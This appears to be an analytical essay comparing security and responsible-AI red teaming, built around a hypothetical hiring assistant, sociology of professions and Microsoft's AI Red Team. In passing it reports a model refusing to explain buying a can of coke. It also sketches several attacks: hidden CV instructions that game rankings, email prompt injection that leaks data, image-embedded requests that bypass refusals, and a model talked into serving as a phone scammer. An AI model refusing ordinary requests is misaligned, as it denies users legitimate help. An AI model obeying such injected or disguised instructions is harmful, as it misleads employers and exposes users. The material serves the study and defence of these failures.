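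*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Michael Feffer and colleagues, contains a similar objection. They call a risk "dissentive" when people may disagree about its definition and how dangerous it is, as with hate speech. A "consentive" risk is one where people agree on both, so nobody needs to know the context to judge it. Their examples include leaks of private information and help with phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or money.

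Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers on red teaming and related attacks by the kind of risk they covered. Of these, 69 dealt only with disputed risks (behaviour that may be acceptable in some contexts), 19 only with agreed risks (behaviour that never is), 14 with both and 2 with neither. They think researchers have spent "undue effort" on disputed risks and too little on agreed ones. They add that attempts to suppress disputed content have had side effects, such as a model refusing to explain how to buy a can of coke.

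The count is weaker evidence against responsible-AI work than it seems. The researchers searched for papers on "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting past a model's restrictions, as well as on red teaming, so many of the 69 papers apply an attacker's methods to disputed content. The disputed category also includes requests for bomb-making instructions, because the information is available on Wikipedia, but few people would call those requests a fairness issue. Some of the agreed risks also depend on context. The hiring assistant leaks an applicant's phone number if it shows it to another applicant, but not if it shows it to a recruiter, as it is meant to. Feffer and colleagues themselves say that real risks lie on a spectrum.

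A shortlisting gap doesn't fit neatly on either side. The measurement is at least as reproducible as most attacks on a language model, but two people who agree that the gap is 9 points, with a standard error of 2.7, can still disagree completely about whether the employer should do anything. They disagree about how large a gap is acceptable, and security involves similar judgements. Someone had to decide how heavily a CVSS score should weigh secrecy against availability, and Ciaran Martin, in his hierarchy of harm, asks each organisation to make its own ranking. A good security finding doesn't always come with a patch either, as Spectre shows.

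A team can make a disparity easier to resolve by deciding in advance what counts as a problem. Feffer and colleagues cite other researchers' advice to define problematic outputs, and justify the definition, before any analysis. The employer using the hiring assistant could specify which groups to compare, the largest acceptable difference between them and how many applications to test, then repeat the test with every new version. If a version that ignores employment gaps selects equally capable people and narrows the difference, the employer has something close to a patch.

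This answer works less well for representational harm. No agreed threshold separates a tactful summary from a belittling one, and two careful reviewers may read the same sentence differently. The team can have several people rate each summary independently, then report how often the raters agree. The employer then knows how much they disagree, but someone still has to decide whose reading should count.

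### Who can make a product team listen?

In many companies the people who find these harms have little power to get them fixed. *Organization Matters* brings together several studies of responsible-AI work. Ali and colleagues identified three obstacles: product launches take priority over ethics, companies that run on metrics want ethical concerns expressed in numbers, and reorganisations break up the relationships and shared memory the work depends on. Under these conditions, raising a concern becomes a personal risk for employees, particularly those from marginalised backgrounds. Rakova and colleagues stress that a company's responsible-AI policies have little effect unless its structure fits how people actually work.

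The work also tends to have low status. Widder and colleagues found that coworkers treated AI ethics duties as "chores", and that these often went to women and other underrepresented members of the team. Deng and colleagues describe people who volunteer to do fairness reviews and bias audits, with no recognition from managers and little benefit to their careers. Some end up exhausted. Their experience may help them notice harms that everyone else has missed, so a company that wears them out loses some of its ability to find problems.

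Publicity is of limited help. Security researchers who follow coordinated disclosure can eventually publish a flaw, which gives the maker a reason to act. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* draws on studies of industry practice by Madaio, Rakova and their colleagues to explain why companies are reluctant to release all their red-teaming results, and suggests that companies may not want to inspire attackers. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, all of which found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. They suspect that internal teams may never recommend withholding a model because of conflicts of interest. Security staff face the same problem, and studies of one profession can't establish that the other has more authority.

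Still, weak authority could influence what responsible-AI practitioners look for. Someone who has to persuade a sceptical product manager, in a company that wants numbers, has good reason to raise the shortlisting gap and postpone the condescending summaries. Some practitioners get around the problem by using existing authority. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners can add fairness questions to reviews the company already requires, such as privacy assessments. A product team is then more likely to answer the questions before launch, provided they fit on a form designed for privacy.

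## How do different professions work together without agreeing?

Suppose the employer puts a security engineer and a responsible-AI practitioner on one red team and wants a single report on the hiring assistant. The engineer shows that a hidden line in a CV moves a weak candidate to the top of the ranking. The practitioner shows a nine-point gap between two groups across 1,000 scored applications. They may never agree on which problem is worse, or even whether both count as findings, but they still have to write the report together.

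Sociologists and historians have studied this kind of cooperation in physics laboratories, a zoology museum and a wartime radar project. They weren't writing about AI red teams, but each of their accounts implies a testable prediction about how a mixed team will behave.

### What counts as proof

In *Epistemic Cultures*, the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina (1999) compared particle physics with molecular biology and argued that each has its own way of producing knowledge, even though both test ideas against measurements. An epistemic culture is a profession's shared habits for deciding what counts as knowledge and proof.

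Knorr Cetina's earlier essay, *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, already draws the contrast. It describes two large experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The physicists could not see or handle the particles they studied. They had only signals in a detector, nearly all of which came from something else. One experiment expected about 40 events containing a top quark, a particle nobody had yet found, among six million candidates. The physicists said that purely experimental data "mean nothing by themselves". To measure the strength of one of the basic forces, for example, they counted two kinds of collision and took the ratio. They then simulated the collisions and the detector for a range of possible strengths, and looked for the strength at which the simulated ratio matched the measured one. They spent more time on building and understanding their equipment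 than on anything to do with the data.

Molecular biologists work much more directly with their materials. Knorr Cetina describes their approach as "blind variation and selection by success". When a procedure fails, they change something and try again. They keep the version that works, often without finding out why the others failed.

A security tester who rewords a prompt until it gets through works rather like the biologists, while a responsible-AI practitioner who compares shortlisting rates is closer to the physicists. The parallel is loose, since each profession sometimes relies on the other's kind of evidence, but it suggests that a mixed team will disagree about what proves a finding. The tester will accept one working transcript, but the practitioner will ask how often ordinary applicants would meet the same behaviour. The practitioner will accept a gap in shortlisting rates without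 knowing the cause, but the tester will ask which component causes it.

A researcher could test this prediction by giving people from both professions the same draft findings and instructions, and asking only whether the evidence is sufficient. The prediction is wrong if both groups accept the same drafts, or if two engineers disagree as often as an engineer and a practitioner do. The question has to be limited to evidence because a dispute over whether the employer should act on a gap is about values, and a difference in epistemic culture wouldn't explain it.

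There are reasons to be careful with this idea. Knorr Cetina looked at each science from the viewpoint of the other, which makes differences easier to notice but can also exaggerate them. The habits also belonged to whole laboratories, with their machines and schedules, and the CERN experiments lasted more than a decade. A red team may have a few weeks and borrowed software. If an engineer starts asking for standard errors when given a table of scores, that standard of proof came with the tool and had little to do with the profession.

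### A museum that ran without consensus

People who disagree about what counts as proof can still build something together. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) studies how this happened at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. Annie Alexander, heir to a sugar and shipping fortune, founded the museum in 1908 to record the state's wildlife before it disappeared. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Amateur collectors liked the expeditions and hoped science would give more authority to their conservation work. The university judged the museum by the money and prestige it brought in. Trappers sold skins to the museum and mostly didn't care about the others' aims. Alexander complained that it was nearly impossible to persuade them to kill an animal without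 breaking its skull by hitting it on the head.

Star and Griesemer conclude that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation", and they attribute the museum's success to two things, one of which was standard methods. Collectors used a notebook with a set format to record where, when and in what habitat they caught each animal. They learned to do this without having to learn evolutionary theory, so differences of belief seldom came up. Grinnell also had to keep the rules simple enough for people camping in the wilderness and chasing small animals.

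The other was the boundary object, their term for a document, category or tool that several professions use together while each reads it in its own way. It has to be flexible enough to suit each group's needs and stable enough for everyone to recognise it as the same thing. It is vague in shared use, and each group makes it more precise for its own work. California was one such object. The collectors' maps showed campsites and trails, and the biologists' maps filled the same outline with ecological "life zones".

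Star and Griesemer distinguish four types, and a red team would probably have something like each of them.

| Type | At the museum | Likely counterpart on a red team |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Indexed collection of specimens | Library of past findings and test prompts |
| Ideal type | "Species", a description that fits no single animal exactly | "Harm", or a general threat model |
| Coincident boundaries | Outline of California, with different contents | The hiring assistant, mapped as data flows or as groups of applicants |
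| Standardised form | Collector's record form | Template for reporting a finding |

On this account, the two professions will share a risk taxonomy and words such as "harm" and "vulnerability", but will interpret them differently. An engineer takes "vulnerability" to mean a weakness in a system, while a responsible-AI practitioner may also think of vulnerable people, such as a job applicant who would be badly hurt by losing another interview. If the taxonomy has an entry for discrimination, the engineer may try to make the assistant insult someone while the practitioner compares shortlisting rates. Both can file their results under that entry. Microsoft's threat model may be another example of something both professions can use, because the actor in it can be an attacker or an ordinary user.

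To test the prediction, someone could ask team members separately to define the terms and sort the same 30 failures into the taxonomy's categories. If the two professions gave the same definitions and sorted the failures the same way, they would share an understanding and wouldn't need a boundary object. It would also count against the prediction if their readings differed so much that the work broke down, for example if engineers returned every fairness report as incomplete.

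Different readings alone don't make something a boundary object, though many people have used the term that way. Star (2010), in *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !* ("This is not a boundary object"), objected that users of the concept had focused on its flexibility and neglected its two other parts. One is the working needs and arrangements that the object serves. The other is the way people move between the vague shared version and their own detailed ones. Star also warned that the concept isn't useful at every scale.

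By this standard, the word "safety" is a poor example of a boundary object, since the two professions can use it differently for years without passing any work to one another. A report template is a better candidate if a security engineer fills in the steps to reproduce a failure, a responsible-AI practitioner adds who is affected, and each then uses the completed form for a different job. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects* argues that people who try to create such objects tend to concentrate on the object and lose sight of the process that made it work. A company that hands its red team a ready-made taxonomy may therefore find that nobody uses it.

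Critics have also said that the idea makes cooperation sound too friendly. According to doc.surf's entry *boundary object*, Isto Huvila studied archaeological reports and argued that creating a boundary object is always partly an expression of hegemony. Star and Griesemer were aware of the problem, and they name coercion, silencing and the imposition of one group's view as other ways to deal with conflicting concerns. They also admit that their account covers the museum's director and patron far more fully than the collectors, partly because the university had kept the administrators' papers in one place.

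It therefore matters who can change a red team's shared document. If only security staff can add categories to the taxonomy, and responsible-AI practitioners have to file a shortlisting gap under a poorly fitting category such as "integrity", the team is cooperating on security's terms. A company can keep an unpopular form in use for a long time, so Star and Griesemer seem too confident when they say that protocols which simply impose one group's view "are sure to fail".

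### Physicists, engineers and a simplified language

*Trading Zone*, by the historian of science Peter Galison, focuses on how groups with different aims talk to each other. A trading zone is a setting where such groups cooperate through a simplified shared language. Galison compares them to peoples who trade without sharing a culture. In one part of Colombia, for example, some peasants believed that a banknote secretly baptised in place of a child would return to its owner and bring other notes with it. The landowners who sold them goods did not believe this, but the two groups could still agree on the price of eggs.

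The main case is the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, where American physicists and engineers developed radar during the Second World War. Ordinary circuit theory failed for microwaves because their wavelength is about the size of the components. The physicist Julian Schwinger could describe the waves with the full equations of electromagnetism, but engineers couldn't design equipment by solving those equations again for every bend in a pipe. Schwinger's group therefore adopted an engineers' trick called the equivalent circuit. On paper, they replaced a complicated component with a few simple electrical parts that gave the same output for the same input. Engineers could then calculate in their usual way, and neither group had to learn all of the other's subject.

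Galison compares the result to a pidgin, a reduced language that people create for trade. James Bjorken and Sidney Drell later made a similar reduction in their two-volume textbook on quantum field theory. The first volume gave experimenters rules for calculating what a detector should record, and left the proofs and deeper theory to the second, which was for theorists. Experimenters could use the rules correctly without accepting, or even knowing, the theorists' picture of what a particle is.

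A trading zone can start very small. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison (2010) recalls two groups trying to count certain curves on a surface. Physicists working on string theory got 317,206,375, and mathematicians got 2,682,549,425. Each group found the other's methods almost incomprehensible, but both could see that the numbers differed. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program, corrected it and got the physicists' answer. Joint papers and conferences followed.

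A red team could trade in much the same way. The practitioner supplies 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in an employment gap, and the engineer supplies a script that submits them overnight. The engineer may see an experiment on how easily an input can shift the ranking, while the practitioner sees a test for discrimination. They need to agree only on the file format, what counts as a changed score and how many pairs to run. If they work this way, the team will probably have a small shared vocabulary, with words such as "prompt", "output", "severity" and "reproduced", and each profession will keep its fuller language for its own meetings.

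This would be wrong if mixed teams worked well only when their members understood each other in depth. For instance, members who shared only a thin vocabulary might keep misreading each other's results until the engineers learned why a small disparity can matter. It would also be wrong if no common vocabulary developed and a manager just combined two separate reports.

One objection is that "trading" suggests a bargain between equals. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison replies that the radar engineers had much less prestige than the physicists, who controlled the programme. Some linguists have found that when groups of unequal power come into contact, the stronger group supplies most of the words and the weaker group often supplies the grammar. Galison suspects that something similar happened with radar, where the physicists supplied the terms and the engineers supplied the methods of calculation.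 He adds that the pattern may not be universal. After the war, Schwinger used the engineers' habit of ignoring whatever doesn't affect the output to help rebuild the theory of how light and matter interact, work that led to a Nobel Prize.

If security is the stronger profession on a red team, its words should dominate the reports. Responsible-AI practitioners would have to write of an "attack" and a "vulnerability" even when a benign user encountered the failure, but they would supply some of the working methods, such as comparing matched CVs. The term "attack success rate" already covers attempts to make a model produce a stereotype, which fits this prediction. But the term was familiar before anyone thought of applying the theory, so it illustrates the prediction without testing it.

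A test has to establish which profession is stronger without looking at the vocabulary of the reports, because otherwise the argument is circular. The researcher could ask which profession's objection can delay a launch, or which one controls the testing budget. If security holds that power but the reports are full of responsible-AI terms, the prediction fails.

Researchers have since applied the idea to companies. *Life in the Trading Zone* (2006) examined an interactive marketing firm where people from different professional communities worked quickly and under great uncertainty. They coordinated by making their work visible and understandable to one another, and they kept revising it. Red teams also work quickly on changing products, so the firm may be a closer comparison than a physics laboratory. *Large-scale innovative projects as temporary trading zones* argues that big projects across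 disciplines practically require a shared "interlanguage", but it relies on the Radiation Laboratory again, so it adds little independent support.

Physicists and radar engineers also had more in common than two peoples who meet to trade. They shared a spoken language, a good deal of mathematics and an urgent wish to win the war. Security and responsible-AI people in one company also have a lot in common, including an employer and often a background in computing, so some of their cooperation may need no special explanation.

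The simplified language can also grow into a field of its own. Galison describes how radar techniques became university courses after the war, until students could train in microwave electronics without belonging to either parent field. If people begin to train directly as AI red-teamers, comparing the security and responsible-AI professions will explain less and less about what red teams look for.

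### Who owns the task?

In both the museum and the radar laboratory, each group largely accepted that the others had a job to do. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott focused instead on what happens when two professions want the same job. He argued that professions are best understood through their competition for jurisdiction, meaning recognised control over a kind of work. A profession claims a problem by diagnosing it, reasoning about it and treating it in its own terms. Its abstract knowledge lets it take over new problems by redescribing them as cases of something it already handles.

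One of Abbott's cases is the treatment of personal troubles in the United States from the late nineteenth century. People had often taken such troubles to the clergy. Neurologists began to treat these troubles as disorders of the nerves, and psychiatrists later claimed them for psychotherapy. The clergy went on counselling people but had no rival theory of what was wrong with them. Many ministers eventually borrowed the psychiatrists' ideas, and by then they were helping with a problem that another profession had defined.

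Security engineers can claim the hidden line in a CV as prompt injection, while responsible-AI practitioners can claim it as unfairness to honest applicants. Both can also claim the shortlisting gap, which an engineer might call a failure of integrity in the ranking. In Abbott's terms, Sinha and colleagues claim jurisdiction when they propose making AI red teaming a branch of cyber red teaming, and security people do the same when they complain that fairness testing is "not really red-teaming".

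Abbott's account therefore predicts disputes over who leads the test, who decides what counts as a finding and who approves the product. It also predicts that these disputes may end with one profession in full control, the two dividing the work, one subordinate to the other, or one keeping only the right to advise. An example of the last outcome is a company that lets responsible-AI staff comment on a launch but gives security the final decision.

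A team without open disputes doesn't refute Abbott's prediction. A dispute may have ended before the observer arrived, or the weaker side may have decided that complaining is pointless. Abbott also noted that professional boundaries blur in the workplace, where people pick up parts of each other's jobs. Two colleagues may share tasks happily while their departments fight over the budget. A task that moved from one group to another would provide better evidence. If a company moved all its bias testing from responsible AI to security, and neither group tried to keep it, win it or redefine it, Abbott's prediction would have failed. It would also count against the prediction if people argued just as hard when no staff, money or authority depended on the result.

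One way the theory doesn't quite fit red teams is that neither security nor responsible AI has licences that keep competitors out of this work, as doctors and lawyers do. An employer can usually reassign the work easily, so one profession may seem to have won it from another when a manager has only made a decision about costs.

### One refusal, several explanations

The four accounts can be hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose the security engineer refuses to put the nine-point gap in the main report. The engineer may not think 1,000 applications prove anything, or may take "finding" to mean "something an attacker can exploit". The template may have no field for comparing groups, so the two of them have no agreed way to exchange the result. Or the engineer may worry that the responsible-AI team will take over the project.

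A researcher could tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. If the engineer accepts the gap after a test on 10,000 applications, the disagreement was about proof. If a written definition of "finding" that mentions benign users is enough, the disagreement was about what the word means. If adding a field to the template is enough, the obstacle was the means of exchange. If a promise that security will keep control of the project is enough, the obstacle was jurisdiction. More than one change may help, since people can have several reasons at once.

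The cases are also biased toward success. Scholars who want to know how cooperation succeeds naturally choose places where it did, such as the museum that survived and the radar that worked, so we can learn much less from these histories about how often mixed teams fail. If the engineer still leaves the gap out after all these changes, the reason may be that the employer asked the team to look only for intruders.

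## How did Microsoft's team redefine a threat when it took on both kinds of work?

Microsoft's AI Red Team is the best-documented case of a security team that took on responsible-AI work. In January 2025 it published the threat model it uses for both kinds of work, along with five case studies, so outsiders can see which parts of a security threat model it changed and which it kept. But nearly all the evidence comes from Microsoft, which has little reason to publish its internal arguments or any findings its product teams ignored.

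### A security team with new colleagues

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the team from cybersecurity experts in 2018, according to Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (Microsoft, July 2024). CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) gives the year as 2019 and quotes Siva Kumar's joke that everyone then working in the field would have fitted into a 14-foot catamaran.

The team looked for ordinary security flaws and for evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. A simple example is a spammer misspelling words to get past a filter. In 2020 Microsoft released Counterfit, a tool that automated security tests of AI models. In 2021 the team still worked mainly on application security, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, some of them on the team.

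Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi was leading researchers across the company who studied generative AI from a responsible-AI angle. They asked whether it could do harm, either because someone wanted it to or because its developers had overlooked problems. Ray writes that the groups "quickly realized they'd be stronger together" and joined forces, then added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist. By April 2025, according to Siva Kumar in SC Media, the team also had experts in bioweapons and social psychology, as well as military veterans and people who had been in prison.

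Security and responsible-AI experts were already working together before Microsoft released its AI-powered Bing Chat in February 2023. In an August 2023 blog post, Microsoft reported that dozens of them had spent hundreds of hours probing it. Responsible-AI experts had earlier tested the underlying model, GPT-4, on its own.

Ray's article is good evidence that the groups merged. It mentions no disagreement between them, but it is a company's account of its own success, so it is poor evidence of how smoothly the merger went.

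Microsoft's accounts also differ on why the team's scope grew. Ray emphasises the people who joined. Bullwinkel and colleagues point to more capable models, which brought new kinds of risk, and to a large increase in products that needed testing. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that when GPT-4 arrived, the team's existing tool "broke". All this happened within a few years, so the timing can't establish whether new colleagues or new technology changed what the team looked for. Probably both did. Once the public was using Bing Chat, even a team of only security engineers would have had to deal with offensive answers.

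By October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that these operations "increasingly probed for RAI impacts", and they show the yearly shares for RAI and security from 2021 to 2024 in a bar chart without percentages. The early bars probably represent very few operations. DIGIT reports 67 operations in 2024 alone. If these were spread evenly, about 56 took place by the end of October, which leaves roughly 25 for the previous three years, or about eight a year. A single operation would then move a year's share by about 12 percentage points. The direction of the trend is believable, but the exact heights of the early bars mean little.

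The shares also reflect which products the company asked the team to test. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that 45% of these products were apps and features, 31% were plugins and copilots (Microsoft's name for AI assistants), and 24% were models on their own. About three-quarters of the products therefore connected a model to other software, so the team would have needed people with ordinary security skills however its members defined a threat.

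### The actor no longer has to be an enemy

The team calls its threat model an "ontology", meaning a list of the things involved in a failure and the relations between them. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain its five main parts using the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email.

- **System** is the whole model or application under test, here the email assistant.
- **Actor** is the person whose behaviour the testers imitate. In the example it is a scammer who sends the user an email with a hidden instruction.
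- **Tactics, techniques and procedures** describe what the testers do. The team maps tactics and techniques to MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues "whenever possible", and a procedure is the series of steps that someone else would need to repeat the attack.
- **Weakness** is whatever makes the attack possible. Here, the model often fails to distinguish the system's instructions from the text of an email.
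- **Impact** is the result. If the assistant shows a malicious link and the user clicks on it, the scammer may steal data or install harmful software.

A security engineer would recognise all of this. The main change is the definition of the Actor, who may be a scammer or "a typical chatbot user". Under the older definition, testers would have to leave the Actor blank when nobody intended the failure, as happened with the low scores for applicants with employment gaps. The broader definition lets them describe an ordinary person doing an ordinary thing and then examine what goes wrong.

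The team had already worked this way on Bing Chat. According to Microsoft's 2023 post, testers examined both how an attacker could subvert the product and how it could produce harmful content for regular users. Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, said on the Microsoft Research podcast that the work involves "almost mechanizing empathy", because testers have to imagine how people might use or misuse a product before anyone does.

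Bullwinkel and colleagues go further and say that a harmful answer is probably worse when a benign user gets it than when an attacker forces it out of the model. Security people can accept this because they already treat a flaw as more serious if exploiting it takes little skill, and a benign user needs none.

The team also recommends starting from the Impact and working backwards. A tester of the hiring assistant would start with "qualified people miss interviews" and then ask how that could happen, much as a responsible-AI practitioner would. But within a sentence or two, Bullwinkel and colleagues describe this as tracing the paths that "an adversary could take", which again assumes an attacker.

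Much of the paper's other vocabulary still implies an enemy. In its diagram, an Actor conducts an Attack, which exploits a Weakness and creates an Impact. Microsoft's January 2025 blog post launching the paper called these the main components of "a cyberattack including adversarial or benign actors". That wording, taken literally, means that a person conducts a cyberattack when they ask a chatbot for help and get a cruel answer.

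This resembles Galison's trading zones, where the stronger group supplies most of the words. In *AIRT Wrapped*, a set of slides for a security conference, team lead Bryan (2024) put the diagram under the heading "We learnt a new language". But it would be circular to use the vocabulary as evidence that security was the stronger profession, and Microsoft has described the relationship both ways. In the 2023 post, security-related red teaming was "part of a larger responsible AI (RAI) red teaming effort". In 2025 Westerhoff said that "we're evolving security to include AI". A simpler explanation for the 2025 post's wording is that Microsoft wrote the team's lessons for security professionals.

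Not every Microsoft document uses the wider definition of the Actor. The *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which Microsoft submitted to the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation), describes red teaming as "simulating adversarial user behavior", with no mention of benign users.

### Three cases in one form

The paper's five cases show how the form works in practice. Three of them cover very different failures: a chatbot's replies to someone in distress, gender bias in an image generator, and the outdated component in a video-processing application.

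| Part | Distressed user | Gender bias | Server flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Chatbot | Text-to-image generator | Video-processing application |
| Actor | Person in distress | Average user | Adversarial user |
| Procedure | Talk to the chatbot as that person would | Request pictures of people without stating their gender, 50 times per prompt | Upload a specially made file |
| Weakness | Faulty safety training | "Model bias" | Known type of flaw in an old version of FFmpeg |
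| Impact | Possible harm to the user's mental health | Pictures that may reinforce stereotypes | Attacker gains extra privileges |

The form fits the server flaw best because security people developed it for such cases. Each entry leads to the next, and a developer who reads the Weakness entry knows what to replace.

The team lists "Defense Evasion" as one of the tactics in the distressed-user case, though the label suits someone who is trying to get past a protection. It fits another of the five cases, in which a model that could read images usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when testers wrote the instructions on a picture. In one illustration, the model refuses to explain identity theft until the question appears inside the image. But a person in distress may say plainly how they feel, and the chatbot's safeguards fail without anyone trying to evade them.

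The team may have meant only that a harmful reply got past the model's safety training, whatever the user intended. It may also have found no closer match in ATLAS, where every tactic involves an adversary. But the team maps its cases to the catalogues only "whenever possible", so it could have left the entry blank.

The label "Defense Evasion" could lead a developer to try to detect disguised or manipulative prompts, which would not help a user who writes openly about wanting to die. That user needs the chatbot to recognise the situation and respond well, perhaps over a long conversation.

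The Weakness entry in the gender-bias case, "Model bias", mostly restates the Impact, which is that the generator makes stereotyped pictures. It leaves open whether the bias comes from the training pictures, their captions or some later adjustment, and each would need a different repair. "Insufficient safety training", which appears in two of the other cases, is only a little more helpful, since it could explain almost any harmful answer. The gender-bias entry at least records that the fault is in the model and not in the user's request, but a product team would still have to find the cause before it could fix anything.

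The form also has no separate place for the person who suffers the harm. This hardly matters in the distressed-user case, since the Actor and the victim are the same person. With the image generator, the Actor is whoever types the prompt, while the people harmed are mostly those whom the pictures stereotype. For the hiring assistant, the Actor would be a recruiter who uses it normally. The applicant with the employment gap isn't a user at all and would appear only under Impact, and only if the tester thought to include them. Microsoft's benign Actor covers the innocent user, but responsible-AI practitioners often worry about people who never use the system.

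Microsoft's account of RAI harms has a related gap. Bullwinkel and colleagues define safety impacts as the generation of illegal and harmful content, such as hate speech, violence and child abuse material. Microsoft's 2023 post gives stereotyping as its example of a fairness issue. These are all harms in what a model writes or draws. None of the five cases involves an unfair difference in who gets a job, a loan or medical care. The threat model could cover such a case, with a procedure that scores 1,000 CVs and compares the results for two groups, but the published examples wouldn't prompt a tester to try it. The team therefore took on only some of the responsible-AI field's concerns, mainly those where a tester can point to a bad output.

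Perhaps the two kinds of work overlap most in their methods. In the paper's remaining case, testers created an automated phone scammer by assuring a language model that nobody would be harmed, telling it about persuasion tactics, and connecting it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. Building it took an attacker's method, and the Impact is a person who loses money or has their identity stolen. Bryan gives further examples, such as using a jailbreak to steal data through the tools a model controls.

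Bryan's slides suggest that the team still divided its skills roughly by profession. He distinguishes "full stack" testing, which relies on traditional security skills, from testing of inputs and outputs, which is "RAI centric" and draws on a broader range of skills. A third kind uses mathematical attacks on models. The team's "favourite" finding of the year, according to the slides, was a security attack in which instructions hidden in an email make an assistant leak information to the sender. Bryan came from cybersecurity and was speaking to a security audience, so another team member might have chosen a different finding.

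### How much fifty pictures can show

The gender-bias case is the clearest example of a responsible-AI method inside the red team. Testers wrote prompts that described people without giving their gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss. They sent each prompt to the image generator 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the pictures by hand. A single picture of a male boss would not have been evidence of bias, since any picture of a boss has to show a particular person.

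Suppose that 40 of the 50 pictures, or 80%, show a male boss. The standard error is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) ≈ 0.057,

and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 11 percentage points. The generator's long-run rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 91%.

That is precise enough to establish a strong tendency, because a generator that drew men and women equally often would almost never produce 40 male bosses out of 50. But it is too imprecise to tell whether a modest repair worked. If the developers adjust the generator and the next batch has 35 male bosses, the rate has dropped from 80% to 70%, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four. To halve the margin, the testers would need four times as many pictures, or 200 per prompt, all of which someone would have to label.

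Generating more pictures wouldn't settle what the right rate is. One reviewer may want equal numbers of men and women, while another may want the pictures to match the real proportions in such jobs. Labelling by hand also requires judgement, because an invented person has no real gender to check.

By contrast, one successful upload is enough to prove the server flaw. A mixed team therefore needs two standards of proof, and the Procedure entry in its form doesn't indicate which one applies.

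### Why RAI harms are harder to score

Bullwinkel and colleagues find harmful model answers harder to assess than traditional security flaws, for three reasons. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the testers don't know how often the same prompt, or a similar one, would do so again. They also have little idea why the model gave that answer, so they can't easily predict which other prompts would have the same effect. And because people disagree about what is harmful, the testers need a detailed policy that covers many situations before they can judge the answer.

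This comparison exaggerates the difference between the two professions. A hidden instruction in a CV is a security attack, but testers don't know exactly how often it will work either, or why one wording succeeds and another fails. That uncertainty comes from generative models, so security testers face it whenever they attack one. Only the disagreement about harm is mainly an RAI problem, and even then few people would need a policy to recognise that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a suicidal user.

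The team copes with the uncertainty partly through automation. ITPro's *Microsoft wants customers to start red teaming generative AI systems* describes the five parts of the team's free tool, PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool). A dataset supplies prompts, an attack strategy determines how to use them, a target system receives them, a scoring engine grades the answers, and a memory stores the exchanges. In a single-turn attack, PyRIT sends a prompt and grades the reply. In a multi-turn attack, it uses each reply to choose the next prompt. A tester can use such a tool to try a prompt hundreds of times and estimate how often it causes a failure.

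Microsoft's team still needs human judgement when it uses PyRIT. According to the January 2025 post, language models can recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content in an answer, but they are less reliable at judging answers about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so the team needs specialists in those fields. Microsoft thinks only people can fully assess how a chatbot treats someone in distress. The split between what software can and can't grade therefore doesn't neatly match the split between security and responsible AI.

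Automation may still influence what a team looks for. A team can quickly run 10,000 prompts and have a model flag the slurs, but testing whether a chatbot gradually makes a lonely person more dependent on it requires someone to read long conversations and think about them. A team under pressure to cover many products therefore has a reason to prefer testing for slurs, whatever its members' professions. Bullwinkel and colleagues seem aware of this risk and insist that PyRIT should support human judgement, but they don't report how the team divides its time.

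### What the team leaves to others

Microsoft's red team finds failures, and other groups do much of the work before and after. The team defines the categories of harmful content with the Office of Responsible AI, which oversees the company's responsible-AI rules, and the categories follow Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. The red team can propose new categories when a model has an unfamiliar ability, such as unusual persuasiveness. But it doesn't decide alone what counts as a responsible-AI harm, and a tester's professional background is only one influence on what the team looks for.

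Partner teams run safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts for comparing models. Bullwinkel and colleagues sharply distinguish benchmarking from red teaming, because a benchmark can measure only harms that somebody has already defined. According to Ray, once the red team finds a problem, a separate Responsible AI Measurement Team evaluates how much of a threat it may be. Product teams then fix it, because the red team's task is "only" to identify risks.

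Westerhoff compares the red team to an "indicator light". Measurement is then the full workup, and product developers and platform-security staff are the mechanics.

This division suits security findings better than disparities. A working attack is complete when it leaves the red team, even if someone else has to estimate how many customers it affects. A nine-point shortlisting gap, however, becomes a finding only once someone measures it. If the red team hands over only a few odd summaries of mothers' CVs, the measurement team has to suspect a disparity and design the comparison before anyone can see it. The red team sometimes does such counting itself, as in the image-generator case, but 50 pictures per prompt is a small test.

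On the other hand, this division of labor protects RAI work from some of the red team's habits. Security engineers can't rule discrimination out of scope on their own if the Office of Responsible AI helps write the categories. The measurement team can also study how common a harm is after the red team has moved on to another product. Microsoft's accounts don't show how often these groups disagree, or who prevails if a product team thinks a repair would cost too much.

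Two developments in 2026 could affect the balance. One is RAMPART, a tool that SecurityBrief US describes as turning red-team findings into repeatable tests. Developers can then check whether an old failure has returned in a new version. This should help with harms that reappear, if software can recognise them.

The other is how Microsoft sets priorities for its most advanced models. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company keeps a list of high-risk capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, and builds a risk model for each to guide red teaming and evaluation. Its broader AI governance handles other risks, which would almost certainly include unfair shortlisting. Testers may still check for it, but the framework gives them more guidance on what to look for in a weapons-related capability than in a hiring tool.

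### Asking outsiders for help

On 27 July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* says the alliance is needed because many of the most serious failures require specialist knowledge, languages or regional understanding that no internal team can fully supply. Microsoft's team already spoke 17 languages, according to Ray, so Microsoft was admitting that a varied staff wasn't enough.

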